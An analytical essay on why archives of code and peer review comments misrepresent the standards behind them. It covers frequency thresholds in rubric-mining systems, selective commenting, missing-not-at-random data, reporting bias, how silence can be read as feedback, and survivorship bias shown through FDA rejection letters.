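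The frequencies in their list fall steeply. Of the remarks about presentation, 42% concern clear writing and organisation. Of the remarks about experiments, 20% concern whether the evidence supports the main claims, 1.3% concern statistical analysis, and 0.9% concern whether the experiment keeps training and test data properly apart. Failing to separate the data properly can invalidate all of a paper's results, and other equally serious criteria may be missing from the list.

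If reviewers raise a criterion only when a paper violates it, then:

share of papers with a remark = P(criterion applies) × P(violated, if it applies) × comment probability

In an invented archive of 1,000 papers, with a threshold of more than 1%, some papers propose tools that predict a disease. Such a tool must not rely on information that doctors obtain only after the diagnosis, because that would make it useless in practice, however accurate it looks.

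| Criterion | Papers it applies to | Papers that violate it | Papers with a remark | Share of archive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information from after the diagnosis | 50 | 10 | 6 | 0.6% | Dropped |
| Few typing errors | 1,000 | 300 | 120 | 12% | Kept |

Suppose the conference rejected all six papers because of the first fault and none because of typing errors. The threshold would still remove the criterion for the first fault and keep the one for typing errors, because the formula doesn't measure how much a criterion matters. Even if more careful reviewers had caught the fault in all ten papers, its share would be exactly 1%, which is still not above the threshold. A larger archive of the same kind wouldn't change that share. A lower threshold would keep the criterion, but it would also let in many trivial ones.

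Guo and colleagues still use the rarer criteria, to train a smaller model that proposes extra criteria for each paper. The system also looks for criteria in public reviews of the works the paper cites. Together these sources bring the average to 53.8 criteria per paper. In the invented example, though, the smaller model would have to learn when the diagnosis criterion applies from only six papers.

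The full system covered 80.5% of the criteria that human reviewers had raised on the test papers. Coverage fell to 25.1% without the 40 general criteria, but only to 78.6% without the smaller model's proposals. Rare criteria may matter more than these figures indicate, because the measure counts a criterion only on papers where a reviewer raised it. Common criteria therefore dominate the result, and missing a rare but decisive one barely lowers it.

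A parallel method for preference data has the same weakness. These data record which of two AI answers a person preferred, usually without a reason. Constitutional AI trains a model with a written list of principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) does the reverse, finding principles that would explain people's choices. A model proposes principles, the system groups similar ones and picks one from each group, and the model tests which of these predict the choices. By default, the system discards any principle relevant to fewer than 10% of the comparisons, to avoid overly specific ones. It would therefore discard a principle that was relevant to 5% of them and correct every time. Because the model checks each principle against every comparison, this loss is due only to how seldom the principle is relevant, and comment probability plays no part.

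The method captures real information. Findeis and colleagues reversed people's choices so that a model's usual preferences would mislead it. A list of principles raised the model's agreement with the reversed choices from 34% to 61%. They call the list a "lossy" compression and warn that several lists could explain the same choices. Some of their lists included a preference for wordy answers, which the people choosing probably didn't follow consciously.

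A company can also remove rules it has already adopted because they rarely come up. Over 65 days at GA technologies, 464 rules had at least one chance to run. The system's comments cited 259 of them, and 94 led to a recorded code change. The records don't show whether the other 205 were irrelevant to the code, whether the model failed to look them up, or whether it consulted them and rightly had nothing to report. If a team deleted its uncited rules to save effort, it would probably lose some that guard against rare but serious faults.

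### Criteria that no reviewer raised

RubricReviewer applies so many criteria that the human reviewers of any given paper will not have commented on some of them. Its last stage uses a verdict on every criterion to predict the paper's score and whether the conference accepted it. For criteria that reviewers raised, the training data contain their remarks, which GPT-5.2 tidied without adding new opinions. The system's own review model writes the missing verdicts. Guo and colleagues train the last stage on both the reviewers' remarks and these generated verdicts, which they call "pseudo-golden reviews".

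This is more sensible than treating every silence as approval, but the review model learned only from criteria that reviewers chose to write about. If reviewers mention leaks between training and test data mainly when they suspect one, most of the model's examples on that subject will be complaints, and it may then wrongly report leaks in sound papers. The published results don't show whether this happens. The model's verdicts agreed with the reviewers' on 61.4% of the criteria that reviewers had raised, but there are no human verdicts on the rest. Guo and colleagues describe human reviews as "inherently incomplete" and so don't penalise the system for extra criteria. They haven't run a large study with human experts, which would be one way to check those criteria.

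A criterion that reviewers never raised on any paper can't be among the 40 general ones. A language model that searches the related literature may suggest it, but the final proposals come from the smaller model, trained to produce the criteria that human reviewers had raised.

### AutoCommenter and an existing rule book

Google's AutoCommenter, which the company released to all its developers in October 2023, applies rules that Google had already written. These included formal style guides for 15 programming languages, and for some languages hundreds of pages of further guidance. Reviewers often end a comment with a link to the relevant rule. In *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review*, Vijayvergiya, Salawa and colleagues (2024) describe selecting human reviewers' comments that linked to a best-practice document, which gave about 800,000 training examples. The model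 learned to read a file and give the location of a problem and a link to the relevant rule.

This selection left out every comment that described a problem without a link, including comments on problems the documents don't cover. AutoCommenter also covered only some of the written rules. It came to cite 330 different links, but Vijayvergiya and colleagues don't report how many links there are in total, so the share of all the rules it covered is unknown. They report that these 330 links appear in 68% of the past human comments that contained a link. The other 32% cite rules that AutoCommenter had never raised.

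AutoCommenter also concentrated on fewer rules than the reviewers did. Eighty-five links made up 90% of its comments but 35% of the human ones. The link it used most accounted for 9.9% of its comments and 4.3% of the human comments in its training data. Some of this concentration came from how the system chose its answers, not from the archive. When the model always took the most likely next word, ten links made up 80% of its comments, and when it compared four candidate answers, the top ten made up 41%. An early version also suppressed every answer with a confidence below 0.98. About 80% of the suppressed answers in a sample were correct, and the model tended to be more confident about some rules than others whether or not it was right. Vijayvergiya and colleagues therefore gave each rule its own threshold.

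These gaps are easy to find when there is a rule book, because anyone can compare the rules a system has raised with the complete list. They are also easier to close now, because a current model can read the style guide itself, while AutoCommenter's model could read only about 200 lines of code at a time. Feedback-to-Rubrics and RubricReviewer, by contrast, try to recover requirements that have no complete list to compare against.

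A rule book also leaves out part of the standard. Google changed a rule about Python imports in early 2022, but AutoCommenter, which had learned from older comments, kept citing the old version until the team blocked it. It also raised rules that reviewers often don't enforce. For example, reviewers frequently accept code comments with a missing full stop. One guideline discourages flags (settings that a user chooses when starting a program) in shared libraries, but some libraries are designed to have them, and reviewers don't insist on the guideline in older code. The model had learned from cases where reviewers objected, so it sometimes objected where they wouldn't have. After 15 developers had rated a sample of its comments, the team blocked 22 links. Neither the rule book nor the past comments recorded these exceptions, which reviewers had made by not commenting.

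## Selective commenting and the meaning of silence

A reviewer at Google who accepts a missing full stop leaves the same record as one who never read the line. Selective commenting means that reviewers write about only some of the faults they could have raised, and it affects some rules much more than others. Three factors determine how many comments a rule is likely to receive:

expected comments on a rule = violations reaching the reviewer × P(noticed) × P(written, if noticed)

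The comment probability is the product of the last two factors. The number of violations depends on the authors and their tools, not on the reviewer, but it affects the number of comments just as much.

### Three rules and 1,000 changes

Suppose a team reviews 1,000 code changes under three rules. Names must follow a convention. Code that displays customer data must check that the user is authorised to see it. Code copied from elsewhere must have a licence that the company accepts, and a program rejects every change that breaks this rule before it reaches a reviewer. For simplicity, no change breaks the same rule twice.

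| Rule | Violations reaching reviewers | Noticed | Written up, if noticed | Comments | Violations without a comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | 200 | 90% | 80% | 144 | 56 |
| Authorisation | 10 | 60% | 100% | 6 | 4 |
| Licence | 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 |

A model that judged importance by the number of comments would rate naming as the most important standard, 24 times as important as authorisation, and would miss the licence rule entirely. The company would probably reverse that order, because a bad name only makes code harder to read, a missing authorisation check can expose customers' data, and the company refuses every change that breaks the licence rule. The reviewers' behaviour also suggests that authorisation matters more to them than naming, since they wrote up every authorisation fault they noticed and let a fifth of the naming faults go, but the archive doesn't contain those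 percentages.

The record of comments also doesn't distinguish the 60 violations without a comment from work that complied. Of the 60, 56 were naming violations and four were authorisation faults. Reviewers deliberately let 36 of the naming violations pass, which suggests that they don't treat the convention as absolute. They didn't notice the other 20 or the authorisation faults, so those 24 are evidence only about the reviewers' attention. A model that treats silence as approval would take all 60 as examples of acceptable code.

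Now suppose that authors had broken the naming convention only 160 times, and that reviewers had noticed every case and commented on 90% of them. That also makes 144 comments. A naming violation would then have a 10% chance of passing without a comment, compared with 28% before, but nobody could tell the two situations apart by counting comments. The six comments about authorisation are even harder to interpret, because reviewers may have caught all of six violations or only six of 60. A larger archive of the same kind wouldn't help, because ten times as many changes would produce about 1,440 naming comments in either case.

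### Fewer violations, fewer comments

When a team adopts a new rule, reviewers may have to repeat it for months, until authors learn it and the comments stop. A rule that everyone has accepted can then look as if it had lapsed.

Automation has the same effect, but more suddenly. *Fine-Tuning Multilingual Language Models for Code Review* (Begolli, Aksoy and Neider, 2025) cites research in which static analysis tools, which inspect code without running it, could detect up to 16% of the issues that human reviewers later raised. A team that ran such a tool before review, and made authors fix what it found, could lose up to that share of its comments. For their study at the German software company Lovion, Begolli and colleagues switched on about 450 rules in SonarQube, one such tool. Any of those rules could disappear from later comments as completely as the licence rule in the example.

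Comments made before a team automated a rule stay in the archive, so a rule automated last year may still have hundreds of examples, while one automated ten years ago may have none. The date the comments stopped doesn't show why they stopped, because comments stop both when a team automates a rule and when it abandons one.

AI reviewers worsen this problem because they can enforce rules that older tools couldn't check. If Cursor's Bugbot flags a fault before a human reviewer reads the change, the reviewer has no reason to comment on it. A team that later relearned its rules from recent human comments would find fewer examples of the rules its AI reviewer enforced best.

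### Noticing and writing

The findings of Fregnan and colleagues suggest that fatigue lowers the chance that a reviewer notices a fault. *Towards debiasing code review support* (2024) starts from the hypothesis that decision fatigue, in which people decide less well after making many decisions, leads reviewers to leave comments incomplete and to skip changes that are short, large or complex. In a preliminary test, reviewers followed a guide through the important changes one at a time and skipped none. This result is encouraging for the guide but doesn't establish how much reviewers skip without one. If they do skip large and complex changes, the archive will lose more comments about how parts of a system interact than comments about names.

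Once a reviewer has noticed a fault, writing about it takes time. Developers already spend three to six hours a week on reviews, according to a figure cited by Begolli and colleagues. *Effective Technical Reviews* (2024) recommends recording an issue quickly and spending no more than a minute or so on it, because a reviewer with one hour could otherwise use half of it on the first changed line. This advice should produce more comments, since it separates raising an issue from solving it. But some faults take much longer than a minute to explain, and a busy reviewer may decide that a vague worry about the design isn't worth writing up.

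*Effective Technical Reviews* makes an exception for an issue so serious that the code needs a complete rewrite, and lets reviewers discuss a new solution instead of finishing the review. This is sensible, but one serious fault can then keep every other fault in the same change out of the record.

Courtesy can also give a reviewer who has already made several criticisms a reason to leave out another. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) lists politeness among a team's expectations for review comments and describes keeping a positive tone as a persistent difficulty. In *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025), a survey of people who write research software, one respondent said that comments "can be rather dry and can be perceived as negative" even when the reviewer means no harm. Others had met reviewers whose harsh comments felt like personal attacks. Neither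 paper measures how often reviewers withhold criticism to be polite.

Reviewers may raise only the problems that could change the outcome. If a paper's main experiment is invalid, a reviewer has little reason to list its missing references too. A developer reviewing a fix that must be released today may not comment on poorly chosen names in the code. Whether a reviewer mentions a small fault therefore depends on the work's other faults and its urgency, so a reviewer can apply the same standard to two pieces of work and comment on a fault in only one of them.

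This makes the mix of comments in real archives hard to interpret. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) finds that most problems fixed during review concern evolvability, meaning how easily people can understand and change the code later. Begolli and colleagues cite a figure of only 15% of comments pointing to actual defects. Reviewers may care most about evolvability. But authors usually test their code before submitting it, so fewer defects may reach reviewers, and those that do are probably hard to see. The proportions alone fit each of these explanations.

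### How often people see a mistake and leave it unmarked

No one seems to have published a measurement of how often code reviewers or peer reviewers notice a fault and decide not to write about it. An archive can't supply the figure, so researchers would have to watch reviewers at work or ask them about particular faults soon afterwards.

The closest measurements come from people training a simulated animal. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, asked participants to teach a cartoon dog to chase away rats. A rat appeared at one of 12 points around the screen, the dog ran towards one of the four edges, and the participant could press one button to reward it, press another to punish it, or do nothing. A dog running the wrong way is easy to see, so these participants could notice mistakes much more easily than a reviewer can.

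Many participants let mistakes pass. Loftin and colleagues classified each training session by whether the participant responded to more than half of the correct actions and more than half of the wrong ones. Volunteers gave no response to at least half of the wrong actions in 128 of 227 sessions (56%). In nearly all of these sessions, they rewarded correct actions and ignored the rest. Paid workers recruited online, who taught the same task to a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow, left at least half of the wrong actions without a response in 69 of 519 sessions (13%).

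Loftin and colleagues recruited some of the volunteers from dog-training communities, where many trainers reward good behaviour and avoid punishment. In the first volunteer study, participants with more dog-training experience were more likely to use this approach. Their existing habits probably explain much of the difference between the groups.

These percentages can't replace the missing figure for reviewers. Pressing a button takes almost no effort and offends nobody, and some participants may have looked away. Loftin and colleagues also excluded paid sessions in which the agent had learned less than half of the task. But the study shows that people often leave visible mistakes unmarked, and that the rate can differ fourfold between groups doing the same task. A figure from one team of reviewers might therefore be badly wrong for another.

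### Missing not at random

*Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) gives two conditions for safely ignoring why data are missing when using methods that compare how well different hypotheses predict the data. The data must be missing at random, and the parameter that governs which data are missing must be "distinct" from the one under study.

Van Buuren's *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains the technical meaning of "at random" with a weighing scale. If the battery runs out, the scale misses some weights by chance alone, and the data are missing completely at random. If the scale fails more often on soft surfaces, but someone has recorded the surface each time, the data are missing at random, because an analyst can compare weights taken on the same type of surface. If the scale fails more often for heavy objects, the data are missing not at random, because the chance of losing a weight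 depends on the weight itself. The average of the recorded weights is then too low.

A review archive can be treated as a table with a row for each change and a column for each rule, where every cell should contain "complied" or "violated". In the naming column of the example, 144 cells contain "violated" and the other 856 are blank. If reviewers comment only on violations, the cell is blank for every change that complied and for 28% of those that didn't. Whether a verdict is missing depends on the verdict itself, so the data are missing not at random. An analyst who used only the filled cells would conclude that every change breaks the rule. Counting every blank as compliance would give an estimated violation rate of 14.4%, when the true rate is 20%.

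Rubin's other condition probably fails as well. It requires the process that leaves comments out to be distinct from the standard the model should learn. That standard includes how serious each fault is, which also affects whether a reviewer bothers to write about it.

Some missing comments do less harm because an analyst can allow for them. If reviewers write less about files near the end of an alphabetical list, the archive still contains the file names, so the analyst can compare files in similar positions. The archive usually doesn't record how subtle a fault was or whether the reviewer was in a hurry.

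Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out that researchers have used the term "missing at random" inconsistently, and that an analysis of incomplete data should generally consider which values are missing as well as the values that remain. In a review archive, the pattern of missing values is the set of changes nobody commented on. Li and colleagues left these changes out of the data they used to train a model to write comments.

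When data are missing not at random, Van Buuren suggests finding out more about the causes or testing how much the conclusions change under different assumptions. A small test of this kind gives the range of six to 60 authorisation violations, which shows that six comments are weak evidence of the number of faults.

### What people don't think worth saying

Language researchers call a similar problem reporting bias, a mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, measured it in about a trillion words from the web. "Murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" about 15 times as often as "was on time". Plane crashes came up more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in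 2006.

They attribute this to people trying to tell others something new and interesting. The more a writer expects something, the less likely they are to make it the point of a sentence. People leave out even unusual facts if they are trivial, but may mention a subject they value highly even when they have nothing surprising to report. Review comments should follow the same pattern. A reviewer writing to a colleague who knows the project has no reason to report that the code has a licence or that the data add up.

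Gordon and Van Durme also found a way to recover some of what people leave out. "The tree had no branches" is worth saying only because trees usually have them, so reporting the exception reveals the normal case. Similarly, if a reviewer writes "This page doesn't check who is asking", a good language model can infer that pages normally do check. A handful of comments about authorisation may be enough to teach the rule, provided the model uses their content and nobody has removed them for being rare. But reviewers don't write such comments about a rule that nobody breaks in front of them.

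Teachers' comments on students' writing have the same gaps, and Sadler (1989), in *Formative Assessment and Design of Instructional Systems*, describes what happens in the assessor's mind. He lists at least 50 criteria that people have used to judge written work, from accuracy and punctuation to flair, and notes that teachers' comments contain still more. Nobody can think about so many at once, so Sadler distinguishes manifest criteria, which the assessor consciously attends to, from latent criteria, which stay in the background until something in the work differs from what the assessor expects. A teacher may mark essays all day without thinking about legibility until one is impossible to read.

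The teacher held that standard throughout, but probably would not have listed it if a researcher had asked for criteria that morning. A latent criterion may therefore be missing from both the comments and the assessor's own description of good work. It stays in the background because students seldom break it, so it may be as important as any manifest criterion.

Sadler adds that noticing one criterion makes an assessor temporarily more sensitive to it. A reviewer who has just objected to one bad name will probably spot the next one sooner, so the chance of noticing a breach of the same rule varies. Comments on the same subject therefore tend to cluster, and 20 comments about naming may reflect one reviewer's preoccupation on one afternoon. Sadler also observes that a teacher who marks the same piece twice may reach the same overall judgement but comment on different places or qualities. He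 gives no figures, but if this is common, comments are a less stable record of a standard than the verdicts that go with them.

### Silence as evidence of approval

Despite all this, developers often treat silence as approval. Begolli and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a piece of changed code needs a comment. As examples that needed none, they used code that no reviewer had commented on, taking the silence to indicate "either reviewer approval or irrelevance". They chose this code from the final version of each change, after the author had responded to the review, which should remove many faults but not those that reviewers never raised. For a smaller test on 40 changes, they instead had two senior engineers decide whether each needed a comment.

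Using silence in this way is often reasonable. In the example of 1,000 changes, a change has a 20% chance of breaking the naming rule. Among the 856 changes without a naming comment, only 56 break it, or 6.5%, so silence has made a violation much less likely. If reviewers comment only on violations, the general formula is:

odds of a violation, given silence = odds before the review × (1 − comment probability)

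Silence reduces the odds of a naming violation from 200:800 to 56:800, or 28% of what they were, because the comment probability is 0.72. For the race conditions in the earlier invented example, the comment probability was only 0.2, so silence reduces the odds only to 80% of what they were and is hardly evidence at all. A learner should therefore infer less from silence when the comment probability is lower.

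A model trained to predict comments can turn this weakness into a definite mistake. Suppose it learns perfectly from examples in their natural proportions and flags code whenever the chance of a comment is above half. It will flag naming and authorisation faults, since reviewers comment on 72% and 60% of them. It will pass every race condition, even though it has learned to recognise them, because reviewers comment on only 20%. Begolli and colleagues used equal numbers of examples with and without comments, which makes a model more likely to flag code, but it would still pass a fault with a low enough comment probability.

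### Learning a person's habits

Silence doesn't always mean approval. A dog trainer who rewards good behaviour and never punishes stays silent when the dog gets something wrong. Loftin and colleagues show that a learner can work out which kind of trainer it has.

In their model, the trainer first judges whether an action is correct, and misjudges it with probability ε. The trainer then withholds a reward from an action that seems correct with probability μ+, and withholds a punishment from one that seems wrong with probability μ−. The chance of silence is:

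- after a correct action: (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ−
- after a wrong action: εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ−

Suppose a trainer misjudges 5% of actions, withholds 10% of rewards and withholds 90% of punishments. This trainer is silent after 14% of correct actions and 86% of wrong ones, so silence is strong evidence of a mistake. If a trainer instead withholds 90% of rewards and 10% of punishments, the figures are reversed and silence is a sign of success. If the two withholding rates, μ+ and μ−, are equal, silence is equally likely after correct and wrong actions, so it carries no information. Most code reviewers probably resemble the second trainer, who usually punishes mistakes and seldom rewards success, although the probability of a comment varies from one rule to another.

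Loftin and colleagues built two learning programs, one that must be given the trainer's habits of responding to correct and wrong actions in advance and one that infers them. The second program learns the right action for some situations from explicit rewards and punishments, then checks how the trainer responded in those situations. If the trainer usually rewarded correct actions and ignored wrong ones, the program starts treating silence in other situations as a sign of error.

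Loftin and colleagues tested both programs with simulated trainers on a grid, where the learner had to find which of 192 possible behaviours the trainer wanted. With a trainer who mostly gave rewards, the average number of steps needed was:

| What the learner assumed about silence | Steps |
|---|---|
| Silence usually means an error (correct) | 65 |
| Nothing at first; the learner inferred the habit | 69 |
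| Silence carries no information | 153 |
| Silence usually means success (wrong) | Failed in most runs |

Inferring the habit was almost as good as knowing it, and it also helped with real people. In the second volunteer study, the program that inferred the habit learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for the program that ignored silence. The last row of the table matters most for review archives. Misreading silence usually prevented learning altogether, while ignoring it made learning slower.

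Loftin and colleagues assume that a trainer's habit stays the same, but found that it sometimes changes. One participant ignored early mistakes because the dog was new to the task, then punished later ones. MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that whether people give positive or negative feedback on an action depends on how the learner currently behaves. So silence about a good action may mean only that the trainer has come to expect it. Reviewers may likewise treat a newcomer's code differently from a veteran's, in which case the same silence would mean something different for each author.

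### Silence as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) argue more generally in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that silence is informative. They treat many kinds of human behaviour as choices that a robot can learn from. To interpret a choice, the robot has to know what else the person could have done and what each option would have led to. If someone can switch a robot off but lets it continue, that choice is evidence that they prefer what the robot was going to do over stopping it.

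Jeon and colleagues assume that people choose well but not perfectly. The probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to exp(β × value), where the value is how good the result would be and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, so the choice reveals nothing.

A reviewer can either comment, which leads to a corrected change, or say nothing, which leaves the change as it stands. Jeon and colleagues mention that their model could include the person's own effort. Suppose, as an invented example, that a comment takes one unit of effort and β is 3. A reviewer who knows about a serious fault that would do three units of harm then stays silent 0.2% of the time. The figure is 82% for a minor fault that would do half a unit of harm, and 95% for code with no fault. Silence would therefore almost rule out a serious fault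 but leave a minor one quite possible. Reviewers' silences could reveal their priorities in this way, including the exceptions that Google's developers made to the written rules.

But the calculation holds only if the reviewer noticed the fault. If reviewers notice only 60% of serious faults and treat the rest as sound code, the chance of silence after a serious fault rises from 0.2% to 38%. A learner that ignored this would estimate that silence is about 385 times as likely for sound code as for code with a serious fault, when the true ratio is 2.5.

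Jeon and colleagues warn about this kind of error. They call an unstated set of options "risky" because the learner may be wrong about what the person was choosing between. If a reviewer could also speak to the author or correct the code without comment, silence in the archive doesn't mean that the reviewer accepted the work. In one of their simulations, a person could either correct a robot or switch it off, and the robot also learned from which option the person chose. This improved learning when the person chose sensibly. When the person chose at random but the robot assumed the choice was deliberate, its conclusions were far off. Jeon and colleagues advise dropping that assumption for people who choose poorly.

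Their approach also suggests a way to find rules that reviewers have never mentioned. They discuss earlier work by Shah and colleagues in which a robot sees an unmarked carpet beside a path and infers that people have avoided walking on it. Similarly, if every file in a company's code has an approved licence, a model could infer that one may be required. It would still have to distinguish requirements from habits, because every file may also use the same colour scheme for no particular reason.

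### Archives with many reviewers

Both approaches need a model of when the person speaks, which the learner must know in advance or estimate. Loftin and colleagues could estimate it because one person trained each agent, the same few situations came up repeatedly, and explicit feedback eventually showed which actions were right. The learner could then count how often the trainer had stayed silent after a known mistake.

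Public collections of code reviews meet almost none of these conditions. In *Too Noisy To Learn*, Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025) describe a training set, built by Li and colleagues, that covers more than 1,000 software repositories. They note that the quality of review comments varies with reviewers' experience, their limited time and the standards of each project. The set has about 116,000 comments, so the average is at most 116 per repository, spread across all its reviewers and rules. Each training example contains only a comment and a few lines of code, so a model can't tell which comments came from the same reviewer.

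Applying one average comment rate to all reviewers gives wrong estimates of what their silence means when their rates differ. Suppose one reviewer comments on 90% of naming violations and another on 10%, each reviews half of the changes, and 20% of all changes contain a violation. After silence from the first reviewer, the chance of a violation is 2.4%, and after silence from the second it is 18%. A model that used only the average comment rate, 50%, would estimate 11% in both cases, which is too high for the first reviewer and too low for the second.

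A company's own archive is more promising. It identifies the reviewers, some of whom stay for years, and the team applies roughly the same standard throughout. But the learner still needs to find the violations that nobody commented on, and the comments don't show them. The same 144 comments could come from 200 violations or from 160. Faults discovered later, or a check of old changes by another method, can reveal some of the missing violations.

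Reviews of research papers give a little evidence about what silence means, because several people review the same paper. If one reviewer points out a real fault and another doesn't mention it, the second reviewer's silence didn't mean the fault was absent. That reviewer may have missed it or chosen not to write about it, and the reviews don't show which. ICLR also withholds its reviewers' names from the public, so an outsider can't follow one reviewer's habits from paper to paper.

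One of Loftin and colleagues' programs ignored silence and learned more slowly as a result. The effect is worse for a model that writes reviews, which may comment on everything if it never learns from code that reviewers left alone. Developers therefore have to use some silences. The best candidates are silences about faults that are easy to see and that the reviewer usually mentions. Developers have much less reason to label uncommented code as correct when the possible fault is subtle, such as a missing authorisation check.

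## Survivorship: which reviews and comments remain

A survivorship effect is a distortion that arises because only some reviewed work, or only some comments, remain in the archive or training set. Organisations don't keep or publish every review, so an archive could lack most of the serious faults even if reviewers wrote down every fault they saw. This effect occurs after the reviewer has written the comment, whereas selective commenting happens before.

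In the best-known example, the statistician Abraham Wald studied damage to American aircraft that had returned from missions in the Second World War. These aircraft had few hits on their engines because most aircraft hit there had crashed, so the places with the fewest holes most needed armour.

### One hundred papers

Suppose a conference reviews 100 papers, accepts 30 and publishes only the reviews of those 30. Forty papers have a fatal flaw, such as data that can't support the main claim, and the conference rejects 38 of them. Fifty have a minor flaw, such as badly labelled charts, that doesn't affect the decision, so about 15 of them are accepted. Assume that reviewers comment on every flaw, so that selective commenting plays no part in the example.

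| | Fatal flaw | Minor flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with the flaw | 40 | 50 |
| Rejected | 38 | 35 |
| Accepted | 2 | 15 |
| Share of all 100 papers | 40% | 50% |
| Share of the 30 papers in the archive | 7% | 50% |

Reviewers wrote 90 comments about the two flaws, one fatal and one minor, but only 17 remain in the archive. The fatal flaw was nearly as common as the minor one, yet only two of the remaining comments are about it, compared with 15 about the minor flaw. The conference accepted both of those papers, so the fatal flaw looks tolerable, and a model trained on this archive would have no example of it leading to a rejection.

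The size of the distortion depends on how the flaw affects the chance of being kept:

share of archive with the flaw = share of all work with the flaw × P(kept, if flawed) ÷ P(kept)

For the fatal flaw this gives 40% × 5% ÷ 30%, or about 7%. For the minor flaw the two probabilities are equal, so they cancel out. The more a flaw matters to the decision, the more of its comments disappear. If the conference had rejected all 40 papers with the fatal flaw, no comments about it would remain. Someone who knew that 5% of papers with the flaw get in could divide two by 0.05 and recover the 40, but the archive doesn't contain that percentage.

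The two surviving cases are probably unusual as well. Perhaps the reviewer was mistaken, or the authors fixed the flaw before publication. The model would then learn about a fatal flaw from atypical examples.

### Which reviews of papers remain

*A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)* (Kang et al., 2018) contains 10,770 reviews from four machine-learning and language-research conferences. Of these, 9,152 came from NIPS (now NeurIPS), which published reviews only of accepted papers. ICLR, which also publishes reviews of rejected papers, supplied reviews of 427 papers, 255 of them rejected. A model trained on the whole collection could easily mistake differences between the two conferences for differences between good and bad papers.

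Asking for consent creates another filter. Papers from the 2017 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) entered the collection only if the author and at least one reviewer agreed. The collection received 137 papers this way, roughly a tenth of those submitted. The conference had accepted 88 of them (64%), but less than a quarter of all submissions. An accepted paper was therefore five or six times as likely as a rejected one to enter the collection. Researchers often plan to submit a rejected paper elsewhere, which is a good reason not to publish criticism of it.

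*Yes-Yes-Yes* (Dycke, Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2022) describes a later donation scheme for the ACL's reviewing system. This scheme also asks reviewers and authors for consent, but it releases material only from accepted papers. That rule protects unpublished research, and it makes the archive like the one in the example.

Researchers can avoid survivorship bias if journals give them the reviews of all submissions, not just accepted ones. In *How Values and Uncertainty Shape Scientific Advance in Peer Review*, Smith, Kennard and colleagues (2025) analysed 80,000 reviews of 28,000 accepted and rejected manuscripts from engineering and the life sciences. They found that reviewers weigh a paper's qualities differently, and that editors side with the most negative reviewer when reviewers disagree. If editors elsewhere do the same, the harshest reviews will be disproportionately missing from an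 archive of accepted papers. Reviewers will also seem to agree more than they do, because most papers that one reviewer liked and another condemned will be missing.

Many reviewing models learn from ICLR reviews, partly because of the conference's openness. Using these reviews avoids much of the survivorship effect, but makes the models depend heavily on one conference's standards.

### The FDA's rejection letters

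Drug regulation offers a rare chance to compare an archive that includes failures with one that leaves them out. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides it can't approve a drug application in its current form, it sends the company a "complete response letter" that lists the deficiencies. The FDA long treated most of these letters as confidential. In July 2025 it published more than 200, all about products it had since approved. Most of these were already public in the approval files, as Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy*.

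The FDA announced that the letters would show the most common deficiencies that companies must address before approval. That is a fair description of the first batch, which contained only letters to companies that eventually won approval. But the trade press soon applied the findings to all applicants, as in Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA’s CRLs reveal 74% of applications rejected for quality, manufacturing issues*. The 74% came from that first batch, so it can't show why the FDA turns down drugs that never reach the market.

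Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya (2014), in *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval*, used internal as well as public FDA documents on 302 new drugs that companies first submitted between 2000 and 2012. The FDA turned down 151 of them at first. By June 2013 it had approved 71 of those, and the other 80 were still unapproved.

| Deficiency in the first application | All 151 drugs | 71 later approved | 80 not approved |
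|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 89 (59%) | 28 (39%) | 61 (76%) |
| Safety | 80 (53%) | 37 (52%) | 43 (54%) |
| More deaths than with the comparison treatment | 11 (7%) | 0 | 11 (14%) |

An archive restricted to the 71 approved drugs would make safety problems look more common than efficacy problems, when they were actually less common. It would contain no case in which more patients had died on the new drug. The excess in deaths was only numerical, so some of the 11 cases may have been due to chance, and drugs submitted near the end of the period had little time to win approval. Even so, the pattern closely resembles the invented conference, with the most serious fault missing entirely.

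More recent counts show a similar pattern. RSM's *Insights from FDA complete response letters* (2026), by a consultancy that has reviewed more than 300 letters, finds that manufacturing and product quality were the most common deficiency among 219 products that later gained approval. The reasons differed notably for products still unapproved. In Europe, *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals* examines 47 applications that failed between 2021 and 2025 and finds that weak clinical evidence was the most consistent concern. The comparison is loose because the agencies and counting methods differ. Still, it makes sense that companies can usually fix manufacturing problems but can seldom fix a drug that doesn't work.

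In September 2025 the FDA added 89 letters issued since 2024 about pending or withdrawn applications. According to *Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025), the public had never had access to such letters. The agency also promised to release new letters promptly and to publish batches of older letters about abandoned applications.

The FDA has not released these letters steadily. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, a guest column from October 2026, reports that the FDA paused the releases in April 2026, after a law firm petitioned it on behalf of an unnamed manufacturer, and resumed them in July. In November, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, by the trade journalist Liu (2026), reported an apparent new pause. Whether a letter is in the archive therefore depends partly on when the FDA sent it. The work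 of redaction matters too, because staff must remove trade secrets from each letter. The column quotes a former commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, who had decided against publishing the letters and later said this work was the reason.

Without the letters, the public relies on what companies choose to announce. The same column cites a 2015 analysis by FDA researchers, who compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases. The letters listed 687 reasons for not approving the products, and the press releases mentioned 93 of them, or 14%. A model trained on the press releases would learn only about the deficiencies companies were willing to disclose.

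### Outcomes that nobody observes

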